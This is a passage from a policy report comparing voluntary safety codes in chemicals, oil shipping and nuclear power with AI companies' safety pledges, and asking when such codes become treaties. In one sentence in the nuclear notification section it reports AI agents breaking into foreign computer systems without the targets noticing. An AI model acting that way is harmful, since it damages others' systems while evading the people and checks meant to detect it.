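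In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and even permanent punishment can deter cheating only on cuts of up to about 37%. The exact limit depends on the payoffs they chose and on how much the countries value the future, but the relationship holds generally for dilemmas of this kind.

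Several treaties fit the argument. The 1979 Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, the second of that name, would have allowed the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals to grow by 50% to 70%. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as commitments became deeper. They had authorised sanctions only once under the earlier trade agreement, but under the WTO's 1995 rules a country that wins a dispute can retaliate unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues quote research that the Montreal Protocol, which others cite as a success of trade threats, mainly codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. That criticism applies best to the original 1987 text, because governments later made the protocol much stricter.

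Some evidence weakens Downs and colleagues' case for enforcement. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, although Downs and colleagues suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system made those cuts easier than they looked. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. In Barrett's model, for example, if a cheaper way of testing AI systems halved the cost c from 10 to 5, the gain from breaking full cooperation would fall from 7 to 2.

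AI pledges resemble the pattern Downs and colleagues describe. Companies complied best with the White House commitments that suited their business, while Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, one of the most demanding that any developer had made. A high overall compliance score could therefore simply mean that companies had promised little.

Depth is as hard to measure as the effect of the AI pledges, because nobody observes "business as usual", or what would have happened without the commitment. Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* raises this problem about the voluntary national pledges under the Paris climate agreement. Researchers can at least compare a new promise with what a company was already doing when it signed.

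Governments that want a deeper agreement could admit only states that are unlikely to break it and set stricter rules for those members. Downs and colleagues suggest this may be why many demanding agreements have few members, but they say nobody knows whether states must choose between depth and broad membership. The choice would be especially awkward for AI, since the countries most reluctant to accept strict limits could include those with the most capable developers.

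## What happened to voluntary codes in chemicals and oil shipping?

Chemical makers and tanker owners have made many safety promises, and the outcomes of four of them are well documented.

| Subject | Voluntary arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide trade | Prior informed consent procedure, 1989 | Became the binding Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004 |
| Oil spills | TOVALOP, a compensation scheme, 1969 | Paid claims alongside a treaty until the owners ended it in 1997 |
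| Chemical plants | Responsible Care, a safety code from the 1980s | Spread to more than 50 countries and never became a treaty |
| Ozone layer | DuPont's 1975 pledge to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful | States negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987, with DuPont's support |

### Pesticide trade: a procedure that became a treaty

In the 1970s companies could freely export pesticides that their own governments had banned, and many importing countries had too few specialists to judge the risks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed in 1987 with the London Guidelines on trade in chemicals. In 1989 the two organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent, which they ran jointly from 1992, according to FAO. It had four steps:

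1. A government that had banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons notified FAO or UNEP.
2. The two organisations sent every participating country a guidance document on the hazards and the reasons for the ban.
3. Each importing government replied that it would accept the chemical, refuse it or accept it on conditions.
4. FAO and UNEP circulated the replies, and exporting governments were supposed to make their companies respect them.

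The procedure banned nothing. An exporter that ignored a refusal broke no law unless its own country had passed one, as the European Community did in 1992.

Negotiators of the Rotterdam Convention, which governments adopted in September 1998, took a tested procedure and an initial list of 27 chemicals from the earlier voluntary scheme. They also narrowed the rule for putting a chemical forward, which had proved too loose for a binding treaty. A ban in one country was enough under the voluntary procedure, but the convention requires bans in two different regions of the world.

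Governments began running the voluntary procedure under the convention's new rules in 1998, before the treaty took effect. In 2004 the parties added 14 chemicals that had gone through this interim version. The convention entered into force on 24 February 2004, and the voluntary procedure ended exactly two years later, according to the Rotterdam Convention's secretariat.

The pressure for controls came mainly from importing countries. PesticideInfo's *International Treaties & Controls*, a campaign group's account, credits farmers, workers and communities, especially in the Global South, who began organising in the early 1980s. FAO's director-general suggested a code in 1981, before the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Bhopal probably added urgency, though the political scientist Peter Hough describes it as the inspiration for the FAO code. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio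 de Janeiro, governments raised the possibility of making the procedure binding by 2000. FAO and UNEP then convened the treaty negotiations.

The 1985 code left out prior informed consent because manufacturers and some exporting governments objected to it. The industry's international association later accepted it. One likely reason is that members of the US Congress were proposing to ban exports of unapproved pesticides, whereas prior informed consent kept a sale legal wherever the importer agreed. Many of the first chemicals listed, such as DDT and dieldrin, were also old products with expired patents, so the leading companies had little to lose.

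Of the six conditions for hardening, the one most fully met here was an organisation with a mandate to draft, since FAO and UNEP wrote the voluntary rules, ran them and then hosted the negotiations. The harm was visible, and the proposed export bans served as a backstop. Countries lost little by staying out. The United States signed the convention in 1998 but has never ratified it, and its companies still export pesticides. Verification was also weak because it depended on customs services that were often understaffed. Governments could manage without these two conditions partly because the treaty required little of them. Adding a chemical still requires consensus, and a few countries have used this to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list since 2006.

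### Oil spills: a private scheme that filled the gap

The tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England in March 1967 and spilled 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. To get compensation, victims generally had to prove that the shipowner had been negligent, according to ITOPF's *Our History*. Tanker owners set up ITOPF, a federation, in 1968 to run a compensation scheme called the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP).

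ITOPF calls the Torrey Canyon wreck the catalyst for the voluntary scheme, but tanker owners also wanted to prevent national laws. A contributor to the book *Pollution at Sea* recalls two oil executives discussing how a voluntary scheme might persuade countries such as South Africa not to legislate on their own. He believes such talks had begun before the wreck.

TOVALOP took effect on 6 October 1969, about seven weeks before states adopted the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage in Brussels.

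| | TOVALOP in its first version | 1969 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Governments that paid for a clean-up | Anyone who suffered pollution damage in a member state |
| When the owner paid | Unless it could show that it was not at fault | In nearly all cases, with exceptions such as war |
| Maximum per incident | $10 million | About $14 million |
| What secured payment | A contract among owners, backed by insurance | Compulsory insurance and national courts |

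The private scheme was weaker than the convention but available immediately. The convention took effect only in June 1975, after eight states had ratified it, including five with large tanker fleets. That December, a British minister told Parliament that TOVALOP covered "virtually all the world's oil tankers" (Hansard, 1975). *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), a conference paper from ITOPF, put its share at 98% of the non-communist world's fleet. By then the convention had replaced TOVALOP in the 32 countries that had ratified it, but the scheme still applied elsewhere.

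Oil companies gave tanker owners reasons to join TOVALOP. In 1971 they created CRISTAL, a second scheme that paid for damage above the owner's limit, but only if the ship belonged to TOVALOP. Many companies also refused to hire tankers outside TOVALOP.

The schemes later filled a second gap. States agreed in 1984 to raise the treaty limits, but that agreement needed American ratification to take effect. Tanker owners raised their voluntary limits in 1987, while that agreement awaited ratification. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress instead passed its own law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. States then adopted a new protocol in 1992 that could take effect without the United States. It took effect in May 1996 and raised the maximum for the largest ships to more than four times the 1969 figure.

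ITOPF's members voted to end TOVALOP on 6 November 1996, according to *TOVALOP/ITOPF/CRISTAL (November 1996)* (1996), a circular from the marine insurer Gard. TOVALOP and CRISTAL both stopped on 20 February 1997. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997) reported that owners considered the schemes no longer needed or cost-effective, while an insurance broker warned that nobody knew what would happen next. Victims in countries outside the conventions lost their voluntary cover and had to rely on national law. This gave those countries' governments more reason to ratify. TOVALOP may earlier have weakened that reason by providing some of the conventions' benefits without ratification.

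Nearly all six conditions were present. The oil on the beaches was plainly visible, states could legislate alone, and shipowners preferred one international rule to dozens of national ones. The UN's shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization, had the authority to convene treaty talks. Verification was simple because an unpaid claimant would complain. TOVALOP itself never became a treaty, since states negotiated their own text in parallel. It provided money for victims in the meantime, and the main AI pledges contain no similar compensation scheme.

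### Chemical plants: a code that spread without a treaty

The gas leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The president of Canada's chemical producers' association said they had gone from an "invisible industry" to "one under a microscope", according to *Voluntary Codes*. The Canadian association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985. Its American counterpart adopted the programme in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership.

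The American version had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, emergencies and worker safety. It specified the processes companies had to have, but not the results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member for persistent violations, but by the late 1990s it had never expelled one for failing to meet the code.

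#### How King and Lenox tested it

The best-known study of Responsible Care is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions whether or not they belong to the programme. The sample contained 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

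Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted 246 of them by toxicity. They divided 1 by each chemical's threshold, the number of pounds whose accidental release requires emergency action. A pound of arsenic, with a threshold of one pound, counted as 1, while a pound of isopropyl alcohol, with a threshold of 5,000 pounds, counted as 0.0002.

They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A plant that emitted more than expected scored above zero, and a cleaner plant scored below. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

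Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical model, they improved more slowly by a statistically significant 0.045 points a year at firm level. A second model controlled for lasting differences between firms by testing whether a firm's performance changed when it joined or left. The estimate was still negative but no longer significant, partly because few firms changed status. King and Lenox therefore warn against strongly asserting that the programme made members worse.

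They also found that firms with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. Some may have joined for help and others for protection from criticism. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who saw only the members' falling emissions could easily have credited Responsible Care.

Later researchers questioned King and Lenox's method but reached a similar result on pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that King and Lenox's simpler model did not correct for which firms chose to join, and that their data on plants' output were unreliable. Using a different method and data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution they could attribute to membership. In some estimates, members' air pollution per employee rose by 7%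 to 9% relative to comparable plants.

Voluntary codes may work better against accidents than against routine pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. Another of their methods gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. The size of the effect is uncertain, but a benefit is plausible because an explosion destroys the company's own property, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

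#### What certification changed

The American association's remedy was outside certification, which it announced in 2002 and launched in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years. Accredited auditors visited headquarters and plants, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

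The published version, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. It found that certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

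A probable explanation is that auditors certified management systems, so a plant with modest targets could pass if it had a process for setting and reviewing them. The outside auditor in the White House Accord has a similarly narrow task, and these studies suggest that such an audit could leave the underlying risk unchanged. An auditor with authority to set or judge the targets might do better.

#### Why no treaty followed

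Vidovic and colleagues report that US laws and regulations covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. This increase does not show that legislators copied the programme. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that Responsible Care had much in common with the accident-prevention rules Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990, but Congress and the industry were working on the problem at about the same time.

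States adopted a treaty on major industrial accidents through the International Labour Organization in 1993. The treaty followed the organisation's own code of practice, and few countries have ratified it.

Responsible Care began with a visible harm and a credible threat of regulation, but it lacked most of the other conditions. For years members checked their own compliance, firms that hadn't joined could still sell their chemicals, and the trade associations that wrote the code had no authority to draft international law. Most damage from a chemical plant also falls within one country, so that country's government can deal with it alone.

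### Ozone: companies that came to support a treaty

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed early regulation but pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. DuPont judged for itself whether the danger had reached that point, as AI companies do with the Seoul thresholds.

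DuPont changed its position on international controls in 1986. On 26 September it declared support for a UN protocol to limit worldwide CFC emissions, while insisting that current levels posed no immediate danger. Explanations of this change often group together three influences that acted at different times.

Expected US regulation best explains the timing. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont and other US producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of American restrictions on aerosols in the 1970s, while European rivals went on selling. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. By 1986 officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were calling for an immediate 85% cut, and a court settlement required the agency to decide on new rules the following year. A DuPont manager and the head of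 the industry's lobbying group concluded that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless companies acted. An international limit would at least apply to their European rivals too.

Substitutes for CFCs made controls affordable and perhaps profitable. Substitutes alone cannot explain the timing, because DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s and stopped funding the research when nobody would pay for them. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, with less competition, but only government limits on CFCs would create that market. European producers suspected a secret breakthrough, but DuPont said publicly that it still needed about five years.

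**The protocol's trade restrictions** came too late to cause the change, because formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986, after DuPont's announcement. The final text barred members from importing CFCs from countries outside the agreement, which made it harder for producers elsewhere to undercut those that complied. DuPont cared about such competition, and its support depended on assurances that the treaty would not favour European producers. But Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention the trade restrictions in their account of DuPont's decision.

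DuPont's support also had limits. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The day after governments adopted it, a DuPont spokeswoman said there was no need for treaty-imposed cutbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. In February 1988 three senators challenged the company to honour its old pledge. DuPont's chairman replied on 4 March that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported. Later that month, a scientific panel found that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont then announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

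Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries comply. But Congress went against DuPont's interests when it taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

All six conditions were eventually present in the ozone case. Governments feared a shared harm before scientists had proved its cause, the EPA provided a backstop, and trade restrictions penalised countries that stayed out. UNEP had a mandate to organise negotiations under the general ozone convention of 1985. Fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated the market, which made production figures easier to collect and check, and the largest producer wanted its rivals to be bound by the rules.

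A few companies also dominate frontier AI, and some of them want common rules. But DuPont could expect to sell its customers a safer and more expensive product after the phase-out, while an AI developer that agreed to delay its most capable model might have nothing comparable to sell.

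## What does nuclear power show?

People who offer nuclear power as a model for AI often conflate several arrangements. Reactor owners set up their own bodies to inspect one another. Governments wrote voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and turned them into a treaty within months of the Chernobyl disaster. A later treaty on reactor safety requires little of its members, and the main guidelines on nuclear exports have stayed voluntary since the 1970s.

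### American utilities inspect each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Little radiation reached the public, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing new operating licences for months, and a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it.

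Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over one hundred interviews, is the best-known account of what followed the Three Mile Island accident. It describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a powerful force for change. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when another accident at the worst plant could have forced even the best-run plants to close.

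INPO sends a team of about 20 people, many of them from other utilities, to each plant roughly every two years. They spend about two weeks watching control-room crews and checking maintenance and training against INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but INPO's head reveals them to the utilities' chief executives at a closed meeting, where the head of a badly run utility has to face colleagues who know that his plant endangers theirs.

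Insurance adds a financial penalty. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners share the cost of claims from a large accident at any plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, argues that this arrangement made the plants "the effective insurers of each other" and drove them to create INPO. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is probably right, because the mutual company that insures American plants against property damage requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. But he may exaggerate the Act's influence in 1979, when an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, a small sum compared with the loss of a plant. The maximum share now exceeds $150 million.

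INPO lacks the NRC's power to close a plant. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the top executives left in 1988. The episode counts against Devanney's view that INPO succeeded while the regulator got in the way, because peer pressure had failed until the NRC acted.

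American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO was only partly responsible for these improvements. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, competitive electricity markets rewarded reliable plants, and owners closed some of the weaker ones. Inspectors also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed the damage as it grew.

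### What the world association lost, and what it recovered

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the accident turned people against nuclear power even in countries whose plants were not involved. Operators from both sides of the Cold War responded by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. They copied the peer reviews and the system for sharing incident reports used by the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

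WANO could not copy the institutions that backed INPO. No regulator had power over plants in every member's country, and no insurer could raise premiums for all of them. WANO also divided its work among regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, under a small London office. Before 2011 a plant could go six years between reviews, and some reactors never reported an event to the association, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The utility that owned Fukushima Daiichi was a member when a tsunami disabled the plant in March 2011.

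WANO's members unanimously approved reforms that October. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011), a repost of an industry news report, lists peer reviews every four years, sanctions for non-compliance and a wider scope that included plant design upgrades. Members also agreed that WANO would review each company's head office as well as its plants. By 2013 the association was increasing its staff from 170 to nearly 400, and its new chairman, Jacques Regaldo, said that no reactor was "silent" any longer. Regaldo's slides from the period also list a grade for each plant, which brought WANO closer to INPO's method.

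The Fukushima plant's defences were too low for the tsunami, a flaw in its design rather than in how its staff ran it. The reform that most directly addressed this flaw was also the hardest. In 2013 Nuclear Engineering International described the work on design as "tricky" and its scope as unsettled. In 2018 Nuclear Plant Journal reported that WANO used "high-level design information" to inform its reviews, which is well short of judging whether a design is safe. WANO's regions also took time to catch up with one another. Its chief executive told EPRI Journal (2017) that the London office had gained an oversight role because some in the industry had found the association's programmes inconsistent.

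WANO still keeps its reviews confidential. Its president, Vladimir Asmolov, said in 2012 that it should publish them, but Regaldo refused a year later, saying that "people say things differently when they know what they say is public." He has a point, since a shift supervisor is more likely to admit a mistake to a colleague than to a newspaper. A September 2012 agreement lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, exchange information with WANO, but residents near a plant still cannot see what the reviewers found. This matters less in the United States because the NRC publishes its own inspection reports.

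The White House Accord has INPO's confidentiality but not the rest of INPO's structure. Under the accord, the outside auditor does not tell rival chief executives which company did worst or alert an agency that could stop a model's release, and insurance does not depend on the audit result.

### From guidelines to a treaty in five months

Governments had discussed nuclear emergencies for decades before Chernobyl. Four Nordic countries signed a mutual assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and the agency circulated model agreements in 1967, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* (1987). Few countries outside Europe followed. In 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire said they might need outside help with a major radiation accident, according to the US congressional audit office (GAO, 1985).

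Experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984 to agree what neighbouring countries should tell each other in a nuclear emergency. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985) set out their recommendations. States could choose from these if they wanted to make arrangements with their neighbours, but the guidelines were not binding.

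The Soviet Union did not follow the guidelines it had helped to write. It waited nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident, after radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish nuclear plant. According to IAEA Bulletin (1986), the IAEA's board asked on 21 May 1986 for two draft treaties, one on notification and one on emergency assistance, that would take account of the existing guidelines. Experts from 62 countries drafted both between 21 July and 15 August, and governments adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

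The notification treaty is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The table compares the guidelines with its text, as given in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| | Guidelines, 1985 | Convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
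| Who receives it | Neighbouring states that have made an arrangement | Every state that the accident may physically affect, and the IAEA |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously, on a list that the IAEA maintains |
| What to report | Facility, time, nature of the accident, release, weather, monitoring results, protective measures | Nearly the same list, plus the cause |
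| Joint emergency planning | A whole chapter, including exercises and evacuation across borders | No duty, though states may make separate arrangements |
| Disputes | Nothing | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state opts out |
| Legal force | None | Binding on its parties |

The guidelines therefore supplied the treaty's definition of a reportable accident, most of its data list and its system of contact points. The negotiators, who had four weeks, did not have to write that definition themselves. They added the legal duty to report and extended it beyond neighbouring states, which mattered because Chernobyl's fallout had reached countries far from the Soviet border. A Swedish expert told the final drafting session that states would be accepting binding obligations of a kind new to multilateral agreements, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen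 International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).

The drafters also dropped the guidelines' advice that a notified neighbour should not normally protect its people sooner, or more strictly, than the country where the accident happened. Few governments would have accepted that advice after Chernobyl. Western European countries had restricted food sales, and the Soviet Union was calling the restrictions unnecessary.

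#### How the treaty took effect in a month

The convention's rules on joining let it take effect unusually quickly. It needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signing, without ratifying afterwards. Fifty countries signed on the first day, three of them with full consent, so the treaty took effect on 27 October 1986. Governments that needed a parliamentary vote could apply it provisionally. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

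#### What the negotiators could not agree

The nuclear powers did not want a duty to report accidents with weapons. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of such accidents, even an implicit one. The compromise was Article 3, which says that states "may" report accidents that the treaty does not require them to report. Berthold Moser, in a 1989 article that the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) later reprinted, calls the omission regrettable but explains that states with nuclear weapons would not accept international rules for their military sector. All five nuclear powers promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily, so the pledge supplemented a binding treaty.

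Italy raised a deeper objection. The state where an accident happens decides for itself whether the release may cross a border and whether it matters for safety elsewhere, and it must report only if it thinks both are true. Italy wanted states to report any significant release. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, said his country had delayed because officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). A government that made the same mistake under the convention could claim that it had complied.

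The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, was asked what difference the treaty would have made in April. He answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". He was right about the law, but he could not show that the treaty would have made the Soviet Union report sooner. The case is good evidence that a text drafted in advance can quickly become a treaty after a disaster, but weaker evidence that the treaty changes what a frightened government does in the first two days.

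Reaching agreement quickly also meant limiting what the convention covered. It requires governments to notify other countries after an accident, but sets no rules for running a reactor.

### A safety treaty that asks for little

In September 1986 Blix also said that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards for its members. In 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996 and applies to civilian power plants on land. It contains no mandatory minimum standards. Its preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), calls it an "incentive" convention and commits states to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards".

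The duties are real but broad. For example, a party must have a regulator that is separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and must make all reasonably practicable improvements to older plants. In the NEA volume, Norbert Pelzer, a specialist in nuclear law, describes the design as a mixture of binding and soft law and says that states would accept no other kind of treaty on nuclear safety.

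Peer review takes the place of enforcement. Every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its duties. The other parties send written questions about the report, and delegates then discuss it in closed groups of countries. The process includes no plant inspections, and no court or committee rules on whether a state is in breach. The IAEA sends expert teams to examine plants and regulators, but only when a government invites them.

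After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the convention stricter. It would have required new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to limit releases that could contaminate land for years. Existing plants would have had to move towards the same objective. The parties met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 to decide on the amendment. The United States led the opposition, arguing that ratification would take years and leave some countries under the new text and others under the old one. Owners of older reactors could also have faced expensive upgrades.

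The amendment failed, and the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety in its place. The declaration has similar aims but no legal force, and it calls for governments to report on those aims in their peer reviews. This reversed the usual sequence, because states that already had a treaty chose soft law when they wanted to add something demanding. The American argument about delay may have been sincere, since an amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties. But the European Union had already written a similar objective into binding law for its members in July 2014. Its members could agree to more among themselves than all the parties to the convention would accept, as one would expect from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about deep agreements.

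An AI treaty could easily end up like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, obliging each country to have a regulator and report to the others but leaving the level of safety to national law. It would still require more than the Paris Call, which does not oblige anyone to have a regulator.

### Export guidelines that never became a treaty

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. The group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. It now has 48 member governments.

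The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines list equipment and materials that members should export only on certain conditions. One condition is that the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards, which are inspections to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Members agree the lists by consensus, and each then writes them into its own export law. A company that ships a listed item without a licence can face prosecution at home, even though the guidelines do not legally bind its government.

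The Nuclear Suppliers Group has benefited from staying voluntary. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, its members added a list of dual-use items in 1992 without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify it. They also never had to negotiate with the importing countries, which would have had a vote at a treaty conference. Some of those countries regard the group as a cartel.

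The same flexibility has let powerful members bend the guidelines. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the group exempted India from the condition that a buyer put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. China joined in 2004 and later supplied new reactors to Pakistan, which does not meet that condition either. China claimed that an earlier agreement covered the reactors, and no court could rule on that claim.

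The export guidelines also added detail to a binding rule, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already barred its parties from exporting nuclear material without safeguards. AI developers' pledges don't build on any comparable treaty. The closest AI parallel to the guidelines would be export rules for advanced chips and the machines that make them, which come from a few suppliers and have to pass through customs.

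### Does the comparison hold for AI?

In the best-known use of the comparison, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Later proposals for an international AI agency have developed the idea. The IAEA inspects mainly to stop states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has no power to impose reactor safety standards, so it is a weaker precedent for AI safety than its reputation suggests.

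Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House rejected the nuclear model for AI a month later, because inspectors can measure and trace uranium, while AI has no ingredient that is so easy to identify. In 2025, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that a framework built around a single weapon is the wrong starting point for AI, which they see as a general-purpose technology. Both are strong objections to copying the non-proliferation system, but weaker objections to borrowing from INPO, which never tried to control who had the technology.

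The case for an INPO-like body in AI rests on similarities between the two industries. So few companies build frontier models that their chief executives could all meet in one room, as they did at the White House. A disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. The leading developers also have staff who know better than most officials how a model can fail.

But American utilities in 1979 were hardly competing. Most had a local monopoly and sold power at prices that a state commission approved, so a utility lost no customers by helping another run its reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and details of a failed safety test may reveal how a company trains its models. A similar concern arose in the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. A presidential commission recommended a safety body modelled on INPO, but warned that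 oil companies were more varied than utilities and might fear revealing secrets to competitors. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 inside its own lobbying association, whereas INPO had been independent of the nuclear industry's lobby from the start.

AI is also harder to inspect because it changes faster. A WANO reviewer who returns to a reactor after four years finds much the same machine, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. An AI inspectorate would have to examine how a company tests and controls its models in general or, as Dario Amodei has proposed, keep evaluators at the company permanently. Davis-Besse suggests that even frequent visits would miss some dangers.

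AI developers are limited in what they can promise because software is easy to copy. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could cover the American industry because nobody could run a reactor without a licence, a site and years of construction. An association of AI developers can supervise its members' computers, but anyone outside it can run an open-weight model, including a version with its safeguards removed. If such a model caused an accident, responsible members could share the blame for something they could not have prevented.

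The notification guidelines seem easier to adapt to AI. A group of experts could decide now what counts as a reportable AI incident, what a government should tell others, and who should be on call day and night. If a disaster later made governments willing to sign an agreement, they would have a tested text, as they did in 1986. The Paris Call includes a promise to share information about serious incidents, and the United States and China have announced an incident channel, but neither yet has a public definition of a reportable incident as precise as the one in INFCIRC/321.

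A state that conceals a large nuclear release risks being caught within days, because other countries can detect it themselves, as Swedish instruments did after Chernobyl. This would be hard to reproduce for AI, because an agent that breaks into a foreign computer system may leave no sign that its target notices, as happened in some of the incidents of summer 2026. A treaty modelled on the 1986 convention would therefore depend much more on the developer detecting the incident and telling its government. The expert group would have to define those duties before it could specify when one state must report to another.

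## What does civil aviation show?

Binding rules came early in civil aviation, contrary to the common claim that its safety rules grew out of voluntary codes. Governments signed a binding treaty on air navigation in 1919, when there were hardly any airlines, and American companies asked for federal regulation before they got it in 1926. A clear case of a voluntary arrangement becoming binding came in the 1990s, and it concerned how governments check one another's regulators.

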